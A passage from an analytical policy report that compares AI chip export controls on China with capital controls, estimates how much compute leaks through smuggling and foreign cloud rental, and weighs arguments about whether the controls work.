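Like the leakage share, the calculation divides the amount that came back by the amount the rule took away. The Bank of England collected figures from the branches as well as the regulated banks, so the researchers could measure both amounts. Nobody has collected such figures from cloud providers.

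### What a gap in interest rates shows

Economists can also test a control by comparing returns at home and abroad, without counting any money. If investors can move money freely, equally safe investments in the two places should pay about the same once the investor has fixed the future exchange rate by contract. Otherwise investors would borrow where interest is low and lend where it is high until the gap closed. A lasting gap suggests that something is stopping them from doing so.

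For a tax on inflows, Magud and colleagues give an equation for the largest gap that the tax can sustain:

1 + return after tax = (1 + return before tax) × (1 − tax rate)

Suppose a one-year investment abroad pays 3 percent and a country taxes incoming money at 2 percent. A foreign investor needs a local return of 1.03 ÷ 0.98 − 1, or 5.1 percent, to do as well as abroad. Local interest rates can therefore stay up to 2.1 points above foreign ones. If the gap is close to 2.1 points, the control binds, and anyone still bringing money in is probably paying the tax. If the gap settles at 0.6 points, investors have presumably found a way around the tax that costs them about 0.6 percent.

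A gap of zero may mean that the control leaks completely or that nobody wants to bring money in. A large gap can have causes other than the control, such as a fear that the borrower will default or that the government will later stop the money from leaving. Economists therefore prefer to compare the same borrower's debt in the same currency inside and outside the country, which removes much of the difference in default risk. Even then, the gap measures the cost of getting round the control and is only weak evidence of how much money gets round it.

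The equivalent for chips is the high black-market price of AI servers in China, which shares this last weakness. It is also evidence only about the control on possession, since a company that could not afford a chip in Shenzhen could still rent one abroad. A better test of the control on compute would compare what Chinese and other customers pay for an hour on the same chip in the same foreign data centre. If the new rule binds, Chinese customers should pay noticeably more or be unable to rent at all.

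### Whether a leaky control is worth having

Bengui and Bianchi (2018), in *Macroprudential Policy with Leakages*, ask whether a government should still regulate borrowing if some people can escape, and how strict it should then be. In their model, everyone in a small country has the same income and tastes and can borrow from abroad at a fixed interest rate. A tax on borrowing reaches only some of the people. The argument runs as follows:

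1. People borrow in good times. In bad times they can borrow only up to a fixed share of their income, which depends partly on the prices of local goods and services.
2. If many people have large debts when bad times come, they all cut their spending, which lowers local prices and incomes.
3. Lower incomes reduce how much people can borrow, so they cut spending again and the crisis deepens.
4. Each person is too small to affect prices and ignores this danger when borrowing. Together they borrow too much, and a tax on borrowing can correct that.
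5. The taxed group borrows less, which makes a crisis less severe. The untaxed group sees that the country is safer and borrows more.

The extra borrowing in the last step is the leak. In the model it offsets only part of the tax's effect, so the country still ends up safer. A small tax makes everyone better off, including those who pay it, as long as people might hit their borrowing limit.

The best tax rate could be higher or lower than it would be without a leak. A leak makes each increase in the tax less effective, which favours a lower rate, but the untaxed group's larger debts make preventing a crisis more valuable, which favours a higher one. Bengui and Bianchi fitted a longer version of the model to Argentine data. Crises happened in about 5.5 percent of years without a tax and about 0.5 percent with a tax on everyone. When half the population escaped the tax, crises became only slightly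 more frequent, because the government regulated the other half more strictly. The people who escaped gained the most, since they benefited from the safer economy without paying the tax.

This result is a good reply to the argument that a control is pointless because some people get round it, but it depends on assumptions that fit AI chips badly. In the model, the untaxed group cannot borrow abroad and lend to the taxed group, whereas reselling or renting chips to restricted customers is the main business of a smuggler or an offshore cloud provider. The government also wants everyone in the country to prosper, including those who escape the tax. The main version fixes the share of people who escape. In an extension, Bengui and Bianchi let people pay to join the untaxed group and find that their main points hold, but members of that group still cannot lend to the taxed group.

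If resale is possible, stricter controls can backfire. Suppose a control withholds 100,000 chips and a third leak back, for a net reduction of about 67,000. If the government tightens the control to withhold 150,000 and a third still leak back, the net reduction rises to 100,000. But if the greater shortage raises prices so much that 60 percent leak back, the net reduction falls to 60,000. A leaky control can therefore be worth keeping even when tightening it is not worthwhile.

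### Where the comparison helps

Capital flows and compute are both hard to count because companies can operate through subsidiaries in other countries. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in the Cayman Islands sells $1 billion of bonds to American investors, official statistics record an American investment in the Cayman Islands. The economists Coppola, Maggiori, Neiman and Schreger reclassified such investments by the nationality of the parent company, and found that investors in rich countries had put far more money into Chinese companies than the official figures suggest. The headquarters test applies the same principle to chips.

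Counting compute requires going a step further, to the tenant's parent company rather than the data centre's. This is harder because rental contracts are private, whereas a bond sold to the public has a named issuer.

The British study also helps predict where activity will go after a rule changes. In early results, Aiyar and colleagues found that the leak was largest within banking groups that had both a British subsidiary and a British branch. These groups could move a loan from one to the other, so borrowers had to do very little to avoid the rule. For Chinese AI companies, the easiest option is probably to use a provider that already serves them and has data centres in both Malaysia and the United States, since the November 2026 rule does not cover American sites.

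Bank regulators deal with this problem through reciprocity. Under the international Basel III rules, when one country raises a certain capital requirement to restrain lending, other countries' regulators apply it to their own banks' lending there. If chip controls worked the same way, Malaysia or Japan would themselves enforce limits on Chinese tenants. Reciprocity is easier for bank regulators because each country may want the same help in return, whereas Malaysia has no similar chip controls for the United States to enforce. The gap in American data centres is simpler to close, since Congress can do it without another country's consent.

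### Where money is a poor model for compute

Money is interchangeable and plentiful, so Bengui and Bianchi can reasonably assume that a small country's borrowing does not affect the world interest rate, and that money will keep coming as long as it is profitable. Chips, by contrast, come from a few factories that already have more orders than they can fill. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. To double its 2 million from abroad, China would have needed about a tenth of the world's total, and other customers would have noticed the loss. Leaks of chips should therefore respond less to price than leaks of money do, at least within a year or two.

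Money also moves in seconds, so investors can react to a new control on the day it is announced. Chips have to be shipped, and their new owner needs a building and electricity to run them. Sellers can still rush out existing stock, as Samsung did with memory in December 2024, but they can't ship more chips than TSMC has already made. Renting chips through the cloud is closer to moving money, because a customer can switch to another data centre within days if that centre has spare machines.

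A control that merely delays access does more lasting harm to an AI developer than to a patient investor, because the investor still has the money after a six-month wait, while unused compute can't be stored. A company that loses access to 10,000 H200s for 30 days loses 7.2 million chip-hours, which it can make up for only by using more chips later. But the delay also puts more pressure on data-centre operators to accept doubtful customers, since 10,000 idle chips cost their owner $480,000 a day in lost rent at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

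The largest difference appears when access ends. A borrower has to give the money back if a foreign lender demands repayment, but a cloud customer that is cut off keeps any model it has trained and copied home. If Tencent's rented B200s are all in one place, it could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about the 90 days that the November rule gives existing providers to get a licence. If the rental then ended in February, Tencent would keep the new model but have fewer chips to run it on.

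## Adding up the channels and judging the controls

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. They had lawfully bought or made almost half of this capacity, they were renting more than a third abroad, and smugglers had supplied the rest. Epoch AI's figures can be used to check each part of this estimate except the rentals.

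| Source of compute, through 2025 | ChinaTalk (H100e) | 90% range | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | – |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | – |
| Legal imports and Chinese chips together | 1.36 million | – | About 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 660,000 |
| All chips inside China | 1.8 million | – | About 1.9 million |
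| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | – |

Epoch AI reports that the publicly known smuggling cases add up to almost 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of the compute China bought legally or made itself. This implies that China got about 1.2 million H100e from those two sources. If smugglers brought in a total of 660,000 H100e, their chips made up about 35 percent of the compute inside China. The low end of Epoch AI's smuggling range gives 19 percent and the high end 57 percent. ChinaTalk's figures give 25 percent.

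The two totals for chips inside China are almost the same, but this is partly luck, because Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggled compute offsets ChinaTalk's higher estimate of compute from Chinese chips. Epoch AI's chip database covers only two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon, while ChinaTalk added eight smaller ones, including Alibaba's chip business, with about 160,000 H100e between them. Without those eight, ChinaTalk's total for legal and Chinese chips is 1.2 million H100e, the same as Epoch AI's. The two totals aren't independent, though, because ChinaTalk took most of its Nvidia and Huawei numbers from Epoch AI.

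Both counts use each chip's rated speed. This matters most for Huawei, whose Ascends account for about 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new compute even before H200 sales began, but cautioned that the ranking might not hold for real-world performance. Some chips were also not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies worldwide had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but were running only about 16 million, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use.

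### Checks against newer evidence

Evidence from autumn 2026 could raise or lower the smuggling estimate. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and then said it had identified "substantially" all of the company's chips. If so, the 50,000 chips counted as missing were not missing, and the middle estimate for the known cases falls by more than a quarter, from 153,000 H100e to about 109,000. But two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, claim that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the 157,000 chips in all of Epoch AI's cases, though nobody knows how many chips are counted in both figures.

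Electricity needs are a useful check on a buyer's story. A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case. Grunewald points out that running them would take more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

Chinese customs records offer a way to check smuggling estimates without informants. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The goods are missing from the exporter's records, whereas in the trade with Russia through Central Asia they disappeared from the importer's. This makes sense because a Chinese importer of restricted servers breaks no Chinese law. In another case, Epoch AI converted $1 billion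 of smuggled chips into 44,000 H100e. At that rate, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 140,000 H100e, a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

That is a lot for one country, and it includes only declared servers. It makes a very small smuggling total hard to believe, unless many of the servers were ordinary computers, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 300,000 and 900,000.

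ChinaTalk also estimated China's total from the work its chips do, and again got 2.8 million. The two analysts compared their numbers only after finishing, so the match looks impressive. But the second estimate depends heavily on one assumption. Nick Corvino calculated that serving users keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Because installed chips are busy only about 55 percent of the time, that takes 431,000 of them, and training takes another 128,000. He then divided by the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are working at a given moment, which he put at 20 percent:

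(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million

The result is 1.9 million at 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent. The match depends on a guess of 20 percent, so it is weak support for the first estimate.

An official Chinese figure may be a better check. A reader's comment under the first ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations a second). If these are 16-bit operations, as is usual in Chinese statistics, the figure is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. That is slightly below both estimates for chips inside China, as we would expect if officials missed some of the smuggled chips.

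### How the mix changed in 2026

Under one early forecast for 2026, China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s, or roughly 800,000 H100e. Licensed H200s would provide about 60 percent of this and Huawei's Ascends about 25 percent. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Ascends that foreign factories made for Huawei through proxies.

Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, compared with about 480,000 in the forecast. If the rest of the forecast was right, China acquired about 360,000 H100e, and smuggling and proxies supplied a third of that instead of the forecast 15 percent. Their share would have risen because Beijing kept legal chips out, even though smuggling was no higher than forecast.

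Grunewald also estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up "almost half" of China's compute. ChinaTalk's figures for 2025 put the share at 52 percent, and combining Epoch AI's smuggling estimate with ChinaTalk's rental estimate puts it at 58 percent. Another year of Huawei production would lower both percentages, so "almost half" is plausible.

Rental was forecast to be the fastest-growing channel. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, gives a forecast of 2.8 million H100e rented abroad by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026. That rented compute alone would equal all the compute China had in 2025. The forecast predates the November rule, so it is a useful benchmark for judging the rule.

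### How much China would have had without the controls

The leakage share depends on how much of the world's roughly 22 million H100e China would have held without controls.

China's share of Nvidia's sales is the closest evidence of how much it would buy without controls. Epoch AI puts that share at 19 to 20 percent of data-centre sales until late 2023. Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 during that period, and those chips were nearly as powerful as the unrestricted versions, so the market was close to one without controls. The share was about 13 percent in 2024 and early 2025, when the H20 was the best Nvidia chip they could buy.

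Twenty percent may be too high for the whole period. Most of the world's AI chips are recent, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion in the year to January 2025. American companies drove much of that boom. To keep a 19 percent share, Chinese buyers would have had to spend about $22 billion in the later year. Nvidia's sales also exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, and Chinese companies cannot buy those chips. But China would also have had some domestic chips.

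AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* makes a higher estimate possible. It estimates that China had about 15 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2024, and tentatively that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. Without that markup, the same spending would have bought them 1.6 times as much compute, or 24 percent of the total. Epoch AI's figures imply that China held only about 8.5 percent at the end of 2025. Starting from that share, the same calculation gives 14 percent.

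A range of 13 to 24 percent is therefore reasonable. At 20 percent, China would have had 4.4 million H100e:

Leakage share = 660,000 ÷ (4.4 million − 1.2 million) ≈ 21%

| China's share of world compute without controls | Smuggled: 290,000 H100e | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17% | 40% | 96% |
| 20% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| 24% | 7% | 16% | 39% |

With the median smuggling estimate, smuggling offset between a sixth and two fifths of the compute that the controls withheld. Using a world total of 20 million H100e instead of 22 million raises the central figure only from 21 to 24 percent. The result depends far more on the share of world compute that China would have held without controls. If that share were just 10 percent, the leakage share would be 66 percent, but the controls would have withheld very little.

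### What the calculation leaves out

The result depends most on how rental is counted. If the million or so H100e that China rents abroad count as leaks, the central leakage share rises from 21 to 52 percent. With a counterfactual of 13 percent, smuggled and rented chips would together fill the whole gap. If rental counts as permitted, the gap shrinks to 2.2 million and smuggling fills 30 percent of it. Neither version is quite right, because Chinese companies would have rented some foreign chips anyway to serve users abroad.

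The calculation also treats every Huawei chip as Chinese production, although many contain dies that TSMC made for Huawei's proxies. If half of the 700,000 H100e in Ascend chips came from such dies, leaked compute would rise to about 1 million H100e and the share to 28 percent.

Some Chinese production may exist only because the controls gave Huawei and its rivals more customers. Those chips aren't leaks, but they replace part of what the controls took away. If they amount to 300,000 H100e, a figure nobody has measured, then the controls removed 3.5 million H100e and China recovered 960,000, or 27 percent, by smuggling or substitution. But without the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, China might have made many more chips of its own, and the counterfactual supply would then be higher than any figure based on Nvidia's sales.

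### What Chinese developers say about shortages

In July 2024, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted by TIME. People who favour the controls often treat such remarks as admissions that the controls work. This reading has some merit, because a company that wanted looser controls might do better to insist that they were useless, as Jensen Huang does.

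But Chinese developers also have other reasons to say they lack chips. Beijing decides who may import H200s, so complaining about shortages could help a company get some. A good model also looks more impressive if its developer seems to have had few chips. Corvino thinks Chinese laboratories have strong incentives to understate their compute, both to appear efficient and to avoid attention from export-control officials. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, and he raised that by half in his calculations. His adjustment is a guess at the effect of a real incentive. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, owned by a drone distributor that bought them from an online liquor seller's subsidiary. Moonshot disputes the documents, but if they are accurate, it has an obvious reason not to describe its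 hardware in detail.

What companies pay for and build is better evidence. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan described how DeepSeek and Moonshot have redesigned attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. DeepSeek's version skips most of the comparisons between tokens, and Z.ai has adopted it. These designs save computing power and memory, which a company short of chips would want. But they would also save money for a company with plenty of chips, so they don't prove a shortage.

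Liang's complaint is hard to reconcile with CNAS's finding that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in 2024. A company with ample money could apparently have bought more chips. Perhaps it didn't want to break American rules, or couldn't get enough of them in one place for a large cluster.

Complaints in 2026 are easier to believe. Corvino notes that global AI use, measured in tokens, has grown about fivefold a year. If China's use grew that fast in 2026, serving users and training models would require about 2.3 million installed H100e by the end of the year, up from 560,000. That would take up most of the compute China had in 2025, including what it rented. High server prices and Moonshot's halt to new subscriptions are consistent with such tight supply.

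### The case for enforcing the controls harder

Supporters of stricter enforcement can accept every leak described so far and still argue that the controls work. Even with smuggling, China had less than half the compute inside its borders that it would have had under a 20 percent counterfactual, and its own factories are not close to filling the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a forecast that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

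They can also argue that many leaks resulted from official choices. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. The department also delayed for months before putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. It added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on 23 November. If officials knew about a leak and left it open, the leak is poor evidence that they couldn't have closed it.

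Rhodium Group estimates that America would have 12 times China's compute in 2027, rather than 6 times, if it strictly enforced controls on smuggling and remote access and stopped licensing H200s. Much of the difference would come from ending China's rental of American compute. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold. That is about 6 times the 2.8 million available to China, but 9 times the 1.8 million inside the country. So in this scenario, enforcing the November rule may widen America's lead more than catching smugglers would.

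The advantage may not last. In the same scenario, the American lead in 2030 is 17-fold if Chinese chip production grows slowly but only 5-fold if it grows quickly, so this view depends on memory and equipment controls as much as on inspections in Malaysia. It would be much harder to defend if Chinese companies were renting close to 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2027 despite the rule, or if Huawei found a large domestic source of memory.

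### The case that they leak and give away a market

Opponents argue that the controls let through enough chips for China to train excellent models, while depriving American companies of a large market and giving Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. They can cite the upper half of the leakage estimates, the small capability gap and the fall in China's share of Nvidia's sales from 19 to 13 percent. That fall is equivalent to about $7 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2025. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seems to have accelerated as the controls tightened, and that developers are adapting more models to Chinese hardware. These changes may be hard to reverse.

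Rhodium Group's other scenario, in which President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers, helps this side. The American lead peaks at 7 times China's compute in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 times by 2030, depending on Chinese production. The United States would still be well ahead, its companies would earn the revenue, and it could observe the users and cut them off. But the scenario assumes that officials stop smuggling and unregulated rental, so it doesn't support giving up on enforcement.

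The two halves of this argument partly conflict. Nvidia earned money on nearly every smuggled chip and on the chips Chinese companies rent, so it loses less of the market when the controls leak more. The argument is strongest if smuggled and rented chips go to a few leading developers while ordinary Chinese customers switch to Huawei. Even then, Nvidia loses little as long as other buyers want more chips than it can make.

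Sales data could test this. If Nvidia had unsold chips while Huawei was winning customers outside China, the commercial cost would be clear. If Chinese buyers returned to Nvidia whenever both governments let them, that would show the market was closed only temporarily. Their requests for 3.4 million licensed Nvidia and AMD chips suggest they would return. A long shortage of memory at Huawei would also be evidence against the claim that the controls are creating a serious competitor.

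### The case that they limit how much AI China can run

A third view is that people on both sides pay too much attention to the best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that America's real advantage is its total compute, which lets it run about ten times as many AI workers as China. A Chinese company might match the best American model and still be unable to run enough copies to transform China's economy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar argument based on a 9-to-1 compute advantage. On this view, the controls can work well even if the capability gap is small, because they mostly affect total compute, which model rankings don't measure.

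This view fits the evidence better than the other two, but it relies heavily on a ratio that people calculate in different ways. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American advantage at about seven times. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* projects that the compute China owns in 2026 will be less than 5 percent of America's, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. Both figures can be right only if American companies add compute far faster than Chinese ones during the year. Measuring compute in H100 equivalents also understates how well H20s run models, which is the activity this view is about.

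National totals can also mislead, because Google and Meta use many of their chips for other work. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably had less than 4 million H100e between them at the end of 2025, and China's 2.8 million is not so far behind. Any single American developer could lose its advantage if Beijing made its companies pool their chips for one project, an objection Parrack considers.

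The best test would be to compare how many tokens each country's data centres process. If Chinese companies served nearly as many tokens as American companies with a fraction of the rated compute, the limit on quantity would be much weaker than the ratio suggests.

The view would also need revising if the capability gap grew. Freedom Frequency already puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine, partly because of the controls. RAND expected that the controls might have more effect as training clusters grew, since matching 100,000 B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. AI research by AI systems could also widen the gap. If more chips mean more automated researchers and more experiments, as Parrack argues, a country that can run more AI will eventually build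 better AI too. Controls that limit how much AI China can run would then also limit how capable its AI becomes, after a delay that nobody has measured.
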